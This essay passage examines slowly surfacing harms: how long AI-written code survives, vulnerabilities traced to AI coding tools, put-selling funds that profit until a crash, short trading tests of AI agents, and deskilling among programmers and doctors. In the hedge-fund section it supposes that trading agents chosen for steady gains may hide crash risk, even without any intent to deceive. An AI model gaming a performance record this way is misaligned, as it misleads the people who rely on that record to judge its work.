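At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers were making 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. This may be an early sign of trouble. Some of the increase in bug fixes may come from labelling, because the researchers sorted pull requests by title and AI tools write more regular titles. The data did not include the company's records of reported bugs, so it is unclear whether the extra fixes repaired old code or the new AI-written code.

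The researchers describe their measures as "short-horizon proxies" and say they cannot rule out a loss of quality. They also warn that the merge rate, which stayed fairly stable, is not very informative once review has become more lenient. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) supports this with evidence from open-source projects, where agents whose bug fixes were accepted faster or more often did not consistently leave better code behind.

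### How long AI-written lines last

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written code within the same projects, using 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. It tracked each line from the merge until somebody changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, so even the newest lines could be followed for at least five months.

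By the end, people had modified 34.5% of human-written lines, 38.0% of Devin's, and 24.1% of those from assistants that a developer supervises, such as Copilot and Codex. These figures give every pull request equal weight. On that basis, code from the supervised assistants lasted significantly longer than human code, while Devin's did not differ significantly from it. When every line counted equally, neither group's code differed significantly from human code, because a few enormous pull requests dominated the results, including one that contained 41.6% of Devin's lines. Under either weighting, projects did not replace AI-written code significantly sooner than human code. The reasons for changes were also similar, with bug fixes accounting for 35.6% of the changes to AI-written code and 32.5% of those to human code.

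Other studies have reached different answers. The same three researchers compare several of them in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), including work by Popescu and colleagues, by Kraishan, and by Xia and Miller:

| Study | Time watched | AI-written code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | 3 days to 3 weeks | Modified somewhat sooner |
| Kraishan | 90 days | Modified less often or about as often, depending on the agent |
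| Rahman and colleagues | At least 5 months | Modified no sooner |
| Xia and Miller | Up to a year | Modified about as soon, but more often to fix defects |

The most worrying result on delayed harm comes from Xia and Miller, who found that at any given age, an AI-written line was about 49% more likely than a human-written one to be changed to fix a defect. But when Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they separated bug fixes from other changes. Classifications based on keywords matched human judgement poorly, while those made by language models matched it about as well as people's judgements matched each other.

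The results also depended on the statistical method. When the calculation treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 ways of comparing Devin's code with human code from all the projects showed that people modified Devin's code sooner. Only three did when the calculation accounted for a single commit often changing many lines in the same project. Averages across agents can also mislead, since *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found larger differences between agents than between agents and people on several measures.

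Even a perfect measurement of how long lines of code last would not show whether the code works well. A line may stay unmodified because it works well, or because nobody has looked at it since the merge. The netfilter change of 2006 was faulty but survived for 19 years, so it would score very well on this measure.

Bugs are a more relevant measure, and some researchers have traced bug fixes back to the changes that caused them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests were less likely than human ones to have introduced a bug. It also reports that the share of AI-written pull requests that introduced bugs fell over time, and suggests that better models may be part of the reason. They may well be, but right-censoring would also produce this decline, because bugs in newer code have had less time to be found and fixed.

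*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) used a much larger collection of more than 60 million bug-fix commits. For each fix by a human, the researchers checked whether AI had written the previous commit to the same file. This happened less often than the AI share of all commits in the project would predict, which counts against the idea that AI tools routinely introduce more bugs than people do. But right-censoring affects this result too, because AI-written commits are mostly recent. The true difference is probably smaller than the measured one, and could be reversed for bugs that take years to find.

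### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Vibe Security Radar, the Georgia Tech tracker that identified Devin's flaw in wolfSSL, starts from known harms and works backwards:

1. The tracker collects security advisories from public databases.
2. It finds the commit that repaired each flaw.
3. A language model reads the repair to work out what was wrong and which files were involved.
4. The archive's blame command shows which earlier commits last touched the repaired lines.
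5. The tracker checks those commits for the signatures of 40 AI tools.
6. The language model judges whether the signed commit actually caused the flaw or only touched the same file.

The last step matters because an AI tool may have only reformatted a line that a person got wrong years earlier. The tracker's makers acknowledge that the model can still misclassify borderline cases.

One case is in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people control through chat apps. Its owner can restrict it to a list of approved users. In code that Claude Code had helped write, an empty list let everyone in instead of keeping everyone out. Anyone who could message the assistant through the Synology chat service could then give it tasks. The flaw, CVE-2026-31998, affected versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23, which OpenClaw numbers by date. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed it by 24 March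 2026, so it became public within about a month of the first affected version. The listing describes what an attacker could do but doesn't mention an actual attack.

The code would have passed a test with one approved user on the list, and it probably looked finished when the project accepted it. Its flaw took about 30 days to reach a public listing, compared with 379 days for Devin's flaw in wolfSSL. The tracker's coverage begins in May 2025, and most of the AI-written code it could trace was still new in March 2026. Its cases therefore overrepresent flaws that people found quickly, which will make the average delay look shorter than it really is.

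The tracker linked 6 newly published CVEs to AI tools in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The total was 74 when the article appeared and 78 on 24 March, so roughly three quarters of the cases came from those three months.

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number was probably five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. The tracker can only recognise tools that leave a signature. Claude Code nearly always leaves one, which partly explains why it appears most often, whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. Developers also remove signatures. The team could confirm only about 20 cases in OpenClaw, which relied heavily on AI-written code and had more than 300 security advisories.

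Zhao's range is an informed guess based on projects like OpenClaw, but gaps in the data suggest that the real number is well above 78. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories the tracker had scanned came with a fix, so it could not trace the rest. The data also excludes private software and flaws that were never publicly listed.

### Why the counts are rising

The monthly count could grow even if AI-written code were getting safer, partly because there is more of it. Zhao said that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in the month before he spoke.

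People are also searching harder for flaws, as the surge in advisories during 2026 shows. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that the organisations that issue CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs, and many open-source projects are getting sustained attention for the first time. Some of the growth in CVEs comes from fake flaws. In *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of the 55 flaws listed for one GitHub project. All of them had reached the US government's official database. The Georgia Tech tracker should exclude most fakes, because it counts only flaws with a fix it can trace.

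The remaining reason is that AI-written code accumulates over time. Suppose AI tools had written the same amount of code every month since May 2025, with the same share of flaws, and people had found those flaws at the pace in the archive. The count for the twelfth month would still be about twice the count for the sixth, because there would be about twice as much AI-written code to search. With more code being written each month and more people searching it, the rise would be steeper.

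Measuring whether AI-written code is becoming more or less safe would require dividing the number of flaws in each month's AI-written code by the amount of that code, with the same length of time allowed for finding each month's flaws. The tracker has the dates of the flawed commits, but nobody has a reliable count of all AI-written code because so much of it isn't labeled as AI-written.

### The missing comparison

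The studies broadly agree that in the first few months, developers are no more likely to revert AI-written code than human code, they don't replace it sooner, and most of the warnings it introduces disappear. There is also some agreement that it adds to maintenance work through larger, more complicated projects and perhaps more bug fixes, although the size of that effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

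No study has followed AI-written and human-written changes from the same projects and the same months for several years and counted the harms each caused. Rahman and colleagues come closest because they used changes from the same projects, but they counted edits rather than harms and stopped after months. Xia and Miller separated out the changes that fixed defects and followed the code for up to a year, which is still a short time for security flaws to surface.

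Comparing AI-written code with human-written code is also becoming harder. At the company that doubled its output, only about a tenth of new pull requests lacked the AI label by April 2026, and people may have used AI for some of those too. Even careful labels are imprecise. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests attributed to agents and found that the agent had done all the substantive work in 67% of them, while a person had also made substantive changes in 22%. Researchers could compare new AI-written code with human code from before 2022, but the tools for finding flaws were weaker when that code was new, so its flaws would have taken longer to find for that reason alone.

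The best remaining source may be code from the first half of 2025, when many projects were still accepting plenty of both AI-written and human-written code. At the pace recorded in the archive, people will have found half of the vulnerabilities in code from July 2025 by about May 2028, or sooner if AI search speeds up discovery. The 215 projects in *Will It Survive?* would not provide enough data. If 1% of their 2,802 merged pull requests contained a vulnerability, people would have found about 14 by then across both groups, far too few to tell whether the groups differ.

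## Financial positions that gain steadily before a large loss

Some financial strategies make money in almost every month and then lose most of it in one. As a result, a bad strategy often isn't discovered much sooner than a security flaw, even though the market prices most financial positions every day.

### Selling insurance against a crash

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price up to a set date. People who own shares buy puts as insurance against a fall. The seller collects a premium and pays out only if the market price drops below the fixed price. If the fixed price is well below today's, most puts expire worthless and the seller keeps the premiums, but in a crash all the buyers claim at once.

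In 2001 the economist Andrew Lo described an imaginary hedge fund that did nothing but sell such puts, and he called it Capital Decimation Partners. Chan, Getmansky and colleagues (2007), in *Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds*, a study that Lo co-wrote, explain how it worked. The fund starts with $10 million. Each month it sells puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with a fixed price about 7% below the current level and no more than three months to run. Lo applied this rule to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999:

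| | S&P 500 | Capital Decimation Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Worst month | −8.9% | −18.3% |
| Months with a loss | 36 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| Sharpe ratio (annual) | 0.98 | 1.94 |
| Total return | 367% | 2,721% |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Investors use it to compare funds' returns relative to how much they fluctuate. The imaginary fund's ratio was about twice the index's. Its worst months were August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, but the next two months were its best, and it finished the year up 87%.

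The fund's first trade made a profit but could have lost more money than the fund had. On 20 December 1991, with the index at 387, it sold 2,300 contracts with a fixed price of 360. Each contract brought in $462.50, or $1.06 million altogether, and obliged the fund to pay $100 for every point by which the index ended below 360. The index stood at 411 when the contracts expired in March, so the fund paid nothing. If the index had dropped by a fifth, to about 310, the fund would have owed $11.6 million and lost $10.5 million after subtracting the premiums.

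The S&P 500 fell by about a fifth on a single day in October 1987. No comparable fall happened between 1992 and 1999, so the fund's record contains no loss from one.

Real option sellers have produced similar records. *Option Strategies* cites Coval and Shumway's finding that one way of selling S&P 500 options returned 3.15% a week, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.19. It also quotes what the hedge fund manager Victor Niederhoffer wrote to his investors after very large losses: "We were successful for a long time. This time we did not succeed". Hedge funds may earn part of their returns this way. *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* (Jurek and Stafford, 2013) closely matched the risks and pre-fee returns of broad hedge fund indices with simple put-selling strategies.

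Selling this kind of insurance can be a sound business. Hurricane insurers do much the same, but they estimate the possible losses and hold reserves to pay for them. A put seller may also profit on average, even after the crashes, if buyers pay more than the insurance is worth. But an investor may mistake the premiums for evidence of skill and entrust the seller with money that one bad month can wipe out.

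### How an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one

In *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), Foster and Young proved that this mistake is very hard to avoid if investors see only the returns. In their example, Oz manages a $100 million fund and has no skill. He sells options that each pay $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. A fair price is $100,000 each. He sells 111 of them, the most that the fund and the proceeds can cover, and puts all the money into government bonds that pay 4%.

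There is a 90% chance that Oz owes nothing at the end of the year and the fund has grown by 15.5%. Otherwise he pays out $111 million and his investors are left with about $4.5 million. He has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and under the usual hedge fund terms he can expect to earn more than $19 million in fees over that time.

The general proof uses a slightly simpler bet. Suppose an unskilled manager wants to look like someone who beats the market by 10% a year:

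1. The manager starts with $100 and sells promises to pay $110 in total if an event with a 1-in-11 chance occurs.
2. The fair price of those promises is $10, so the fund now holds $110.
3. If the event does not occur, the fund has gained 10%. If it does, the fund pays out everything.
4. The average result is 10/11 × $110, or $100, exactly what it would have been without the bet.
5. The chance of surviving one year is 1/1.1, and the chance of surviving five is 1/1.1⁵, or 62%.

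Foster and Young calculated the same chance for other returns and periods:

| Return above the market | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% a year | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% a year | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% a year | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Imitators last longer when they copy a more modest return. Suppose that 10 managers out of 100 are skilled and beat the market by 10% every year, while the other 90 make this bet. After five years, all 10 skilled managers and about 56 imitators have identical records, so a perfect five-year record raises the chance that a manager is skilled from 10% to only 15%. After 20 years, about 13 imitators are left, and the chance is only 43%.

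More frequent reports don't help distinguish a skilled manager from an imitator. An imitator who has to match the manager's return every day can make a much smaller bet each day and still have a 62% chance of surviving five years. Similarly, an AI agent's ten thousand profitable trades in a year may provide no more evidence about a rare large loss than a single annual figure. The effective record size, which weights actions by their age, does not correct for this, because the trades may all depend on the same event not happening.

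Foster and Young show that any pay contract with a penalty heavy enough to deter unskilled imitators who are indifferent to risk would also deter skilled managers, who would have to set money aside to cover the penalty and could earn more by investing it privately. The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), adds that postponing bonuses or taking them back would not solve the problem unless investors could also see the manager's positions and strategy.

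The theorem shows that such schemes are possible, but not how many managers use them. Foster and Young doubt that anyone uses a scheme as transparent as Oz's, though they think more sophisticated versions probably exist. They also point out that people can follow such strategies without realising it.

In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue that anyone who shares in the gains, bears none of the losses and is judged only on past performance has an incentive to hide risk in rare, severe losses. An AI agent has no money of its own to lose. If a company tries 100 trading agents for a year and keeps the ones with the steadiest gains, it may end up with the ones that sell crash insurance, even if no agent intends to deceive.

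### What a list of positions adds

Anyone with a list of Capital Decimation Partners' holdings can calculate in minutes how much it would lose if the market fell by a fifth. The calculation is as accurate on the first day as after eight years of gains. This is the strongest reason for a reviewer to examine positions before a trade takes effect instead of relying on past profits.

But a list of positions can be hard to interpret. Lo designed a second imaginary fund that never sells an option. It holds shares, buys more with borrowed money when their price falls, and sells some when it rises. This pattern of trading, called delta hedging, produces almost the same gains and losses as selling puts, but somebody reading the fund's monthly reports would probably conclude that the manager likes to buy cheap shares. Chan, Getmansky and colleagues ask the reader to imagine such a fund with 200 different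 shares, where the danger would be easy to miss even if every position were visible.

A reviewer has to know how the fund's positions will change during a crash, as well as what they are worth today. The reviewer can work this out if the fund follows a written formula. But a language model may decide each trade afresh, so the reviewer would have to run it through simulated crashes and hope that it behaves the same way in a real one. Fixed limits on borrowing and losses would be more dependable, because they don't require anyone to predict the model's decisions.

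### How long a record has to be

Investors rarely get to see all of this, so statisticians have tried to calculate how long a record they need. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out a minimum track record length, the number of results needed before one can be confident that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above a chosen level:

minimum length = 1 + [1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²] × [Z / (SR − SR*)]²

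The terms are:

- **SR** is the Sharpe ratio measured from the record, per month if the returns are monthly.
- **SR\*** is the level to beat. Zero means no skill.
- **γ₃** is skewness, which measures lopsidedness. It is zero if returns are symmetrical and negative if large losses are more common than equally large gains.
- **γ₄** is kurtosis, which measures how often extreme returns occur. It is 3 for the normal distribution (the bell curve) and higher if extremes are more common.
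- **Z** depends on the confidence required and is 1.645 for 95%.

Investors need a longer track record to establish that a strategy's Sharpe ratio exceeds a benchmark if the ratio is close to that benchmark, if returns are skewed towards large losses, or if extreme returns are common.

López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns. Its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.458, or about 1.59 a year, which looks excellent. Its skewness is −2.448 and its kurtosis is 10.164. To test whether the true ratio is above zero:

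1. The first bracket is 1 + 2.448 × 0.458 + 2.291 × 0.458², or 2.60.
2. The second is (1.645 / 0.458)², or 12.9.
3. Multiplying them and adding 1 gives 34.6 months.

The fund has only 24 months of results, so it fails the test. If its returns had been normally distributed, the first bracket would have been 1.10 and 15 months would have been enough.

The track record required grows quickly when a strategy is compared with another good one. López de Prado applied the formula to hedge fund indices covering 2000 to 2011. One index of funds that trade convertible bonds would have needed about 7 years to show an annual Sharpe ratio above zero, and 39 years to show one above 0.5. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reports that a new method of dividing money between types of investment appeared to beat two standard ones. Showing this with 95% confidence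 would have taken 117 years of results for one comparison and 52 for the other.

These figures are useful against ordinary luck but protect much less against a rare large loss. The skewness and kurtosis in the formula come from the same record it is used to evaluate, and that record can look perfectly symmetrical if the loss hasn't happened yet.

Suppose a strategy's monthly returns are normally distributed around 1%, with a standard deviation of 2%, but each month it also has a 1-in-100 chance of losing everything. Its true average return is slightly below zero. Before the loss, the measured Sharpe ratio is about 0.5 a month, the skewness about 0 and the kurtosis about 3. With these values, the formula requires a record of just over 13 months. The strategy has an 87% chance of getting through 14 months without the loss, and with these measured values it would then pass a test that was meant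 to be 95% reliable. Its true skewness is about −9 and its true kurtosis about 90, but nobody can measure them from a record without the loss.

Capital Decimation Partners would also pass the test. Its annual Sharpe ratio of 1.94 is equivalent to 0.56 a month, so it would need a track record of 11 months if its returns were normally distributed. Even with the skewness and kurtosis of López de Prado's fund, it would need only 28 months, and it has 96. Selling puts may well have been profitable on average, as the test indicates, but the test doesn't measure whether the fund can survive a crash.

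Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, calculated how much risk lies beyond the worst result in a record. After *n* independent results, the chance that the next will be worse than all of them is about 1/*n* on average. After 96 monthly results, that is about 1% for the next month. This chance doesn't depend on how common extreme losses are, but the likely size of the next record loss does.

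If losses follow a power law, the chance of a loss larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*α*), and a smaller *α* makes enormous losses more likely. Taleb's result then implies that the expected share of the average loss that comes from losses larger than any so far is *n*^(1/*α* − 1) × Γ(2 − 1/*α*), where Γ is the gamma function and the Γ term is about 0.9. For 96 months (*n* = 96), the share is 4% when *α* is 3, 20% when it is 1.5, and 43% when it is 1.2. The unseen share may therefore be small or almost half of the average loss, and a short record is a poor way to find out which. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that these unseen losses are why banks seem to make large profits outside a crisis.

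Recent work has refined the theory but has not removed this difficulty. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026) account for the clustering of calm and turbulent periods. They also show that the usual statistics for the Sharpe ratio work only if returns meet certain conditions, and returns in markets with very extreme losses may not meet them.

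### XIV, 2010 to 2018

In November 2010, the bank Credit Suisse issued XIV, a note that investors could trade like a share. It was a bet against the VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate. Each day, the note's value moved by the same percentage as the price of short-term VIX futures, but in the opposite direction. These futures are contracts on the index's future level, and they tend to lose value while markets are calm and jump when share prices fall. Buyers of XIV were therefore selling a kind of crash insurance. The note nearly tripled in price during 2017.

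A product that moves by the opposite percentage to futures loses 80% of its value if the futures rise 80% in a day. Credit Suisse warned in its pricing supplement of 29 January 2018 that a larger rise was extremely likely to reduce the note to a fifth of its value or less, which would allow the bank to end it early.

That happened a week later, on 5 February. *Material Misrepresentations in XIV's Prospectus Led to $700 Million in Losses* (SLCG Economic Consulting, 2018) reports that VIX futures rose 96%, which would leave an investor with 4 cents on the dollar. The notes' market price fell from $99 that Monday to about $10, according to ETFGI's *Credit Suisse to close 'inverse volatility' ETN after price plunge*. Credit Suisse (2018) announced that it would redeem the notes, and Nasdaq trading was due to end on 15 February. The $700 million in SLCG's title is its own estimate, and SLCG accuses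 the bank of misleading investors.

The note's price history looked good, but investors would have been warned if they had calculated how much they would lose from an 80% rise in the futures. Anyone could have done this on the day the note was launched, and Credit Suisse had published the result. Interactive Brokers' *Risks of Volatility Products* quotes an even blunter prospectus for volatility notes: "The long term expected value of your ETNs is zero."

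An investor cannot tell from either warning when the loss will come, and can estimate it only roughly from the track record. XIV had traded for about 1,800 days. If its daily returns were independent and market conditions stayed the same, there was an even chance that the next 1,800 days would include a worse day than any so far. A cautious investor could have expected a new record one-day loss within several years, but could not have learned from the price history that it would wipe out nearly all of XIV's value.

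### Zillow Offers, 2018 to 2021

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell, using algorithms to estimate what each home would sell for some months later. In the second quarter of 2021 it bought 3,805 homes and sold 2,086, and those sales did better than expected because prices were rising unusually fast. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032.

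On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the value of homes in its accounts by $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes it was buying in the fourth quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had assumed.

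This failure differed in kind from XIV's. Overpaying for a home is a latent harm from the day of purchase, but the loss enters the sales record only when the home is sold. Profit per home sold looked good in the summer because it reflected purchases made months earlier. The record was right-censored, and the rapid growth in purchases made that worse.

A better measure would have been the difference between what Zillow had paid for its unsold homes and what they would sell for that week. The company could have estimated those prices by quickly selling a random sample, though it would probably have had to accept less for a fast sale. The ratio of purchases to sales was an even simpler warning. Zillow was buying three homes for every one it sold, so its possible loss from a pricing error was growing much faster than the evidence of whether it was making one.

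### Trading tests of AI agents

Three public tests from 2025 of language models as traders were all short. In Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about 17 days, ending on 3 November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four lost money, and GPT-5 lost the most, about 63%.

LiveTradeBench followed 21 models for 50 days as they used live prices to manage portfolios of American shares and bets on a prediction market. Models that ranked highly on general leaderboards did not reliably trade better. StockBench replayed 82 trading days of share prices from March to June 2025, one day at a time. Most models struggled to beat buying the shares and holding them, though a few succeeded.

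The minimum track record formula can be turned around to calculate how good a result would have to be to count as evidence of skill after so short a time. With normally distributed daily returns and 95% confidence that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero:

| Test | Number of daily returns | Annual Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | 17 | about 8 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 | about 3.8 |
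| StockBench | 82 | about 2.9 |

For comparison, the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.98 during the 1990s boom. López de Prado's tables show that an agent with a ratio of 1 would need 2.7 years of daily returns to pass the same test. Most companies will have replaced the model several times by then, so the record would combine results from different systems.

A trader's record is even weaker evidence if the trader was picked for winning a contest. If six traders without skill each have a 5% chance of passing such a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 26%, assuming their trades are unrelated. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists failure to allow for this among the most common errors in judging investments. It recommends a correction that raises the result required of the winner as the number of contestants rises. The same correction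 is needed when a company tests 50 versions of an agent in private and announces the best one's results, but outsiders can't apply it unless they know about the other 49.

AI trading research sometimes uses these methods. *AlphaX* (2025) applies the minimum length to an AI strategy for picking Brazilian shares and to three simple trading rules. The second-best of the four reached only 81% confidence that its Sharpe ratio was above zero.

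The short tests are better evidence of failure than of success. GPT-5 lost most of its money within three weeks in Alpha Arena, which is enough to conclude that it shouldn't have traded unsupervised. Qwen's gain doesn't show that it would have avoided a similar loss in the fourth week. Nof1 displayed each model's open positions during the contest, so a spectator could have calculated on the first day how much a 10% fall in Bitcoin would cost each account.

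## Loss of skill and institutional knowledge

Unlike a vulnerability or a bad trade, loss of skill usually can't be traced to something a system did on a particular day. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes to a program, all of them correct. Its record will still be perfect in ten years, so waiting longer before trusting it would reveal nothing. The effective record size would eventually reach the full 10,000, because any flaw would have surfaced by then. But the people who used to make those changes have stopped, and some have forgotten how to make them.

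The people who lose skill are usually also the reviewers, so they become worse at noticing the next flaw. A security flaw, by contrast, damages the program but doesn't make the reviewer less capable.

### Why watching is harder than doing

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem in factories and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and both are harder for someone who no longer does the routine work.

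An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring the process may control it no better than a beginner. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

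Automation can also erode knowledge, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, the harm may not appear until those operators retire.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites studies finding that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Managers often respond by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, the night operators switched to manual control unless a manager was there.

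Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. A clean track record tends to encourage less training, since it seems easy to cut when nothing goes wrong.

Her paper is an argument supported by a few earlier studies, and some of it applies less well to software. A plant operator has to judge the computer's decisions as they happen. A code reviewer can wait a day before approving a change, but the extra time helps little if the reviewer no longer knows how the program works.

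### What documents leave out

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory of it. People who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it supports and why it was written that way. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, which helps them decide where a change belongs.

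One of his examples concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler, although the documents discussed those facilities at length. Each time, group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested a simple alternative.

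Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently, so the harm stays hidden until the next difficult request. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone and recommended that a new team usually start from scratch.

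That is probably too strong now. An AI agent can read a large program in minutes and answer many questions that once required the original team. But it works from the same kind of material that group B had, and group B failed to see what mattered in it. If an agent wrote the program, perhaps no person ever held the theory.

### Learning with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. The 52 participants were software developers, whom Anthropic describes as mostly junior, and none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The researchers randomly assigned half to work with an AI chat assistant and half to work without one.

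Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with the Trio library. The AI assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, had access to a participant's code and could produce a complete solution on request. Both groups then took a 27-point quiz without AI, which tested how well they understood the concepts, read code and found errors.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average on a quiz covering both programs, a gap that the researchers report as 17%. It had no statistically significant advantage in overall speed. The other group scored higher even though four of its members ran out of time before finishing the second program.

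The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors, a skill reviewers especially need, though this breakdown by question type was exploratory. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
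|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

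The two people in the last row let the assistant write their code and had the best average score. This suggests that delegation does less damage if people then try to understand the result. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been keener or more able.

The trial measured failure to gain a new skill over about an hour, not the loss of an existing one. Shen and Tamkin expect more autonomous agents to reduce learning further, because people spend less time thinking about what to ask. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

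Other randomised trials have had mixed results, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares some of them. In trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In a trial of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant instead raised unaided test scores overall, by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

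So the average effect of AI on learning could be positive or negative, depending on how people use it. The trials agree more closely on the pattern within the AI groups, but comparisons within those groups are not randomised.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors who have already mastered a skill are a better test of whether people lose it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

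*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

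Every procedure done with the software could have been excellent, and the software's record would not have shown this drop. It was visible only because the doctors still did some procedures without AI.

Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, however, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises several objections that critics soon raised. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they may have been hurrying. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this type of software did not improve detection, which makes it less clear why doctors would come to depend on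 it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

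| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise to 39.5% was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, and neither group did clearly better or worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, but just excludes a fall as steep as the Polish one.

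Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were using AI in their other procedures during the same months, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have lost little skill because they never relied much on the software, since it didn't improve their results.

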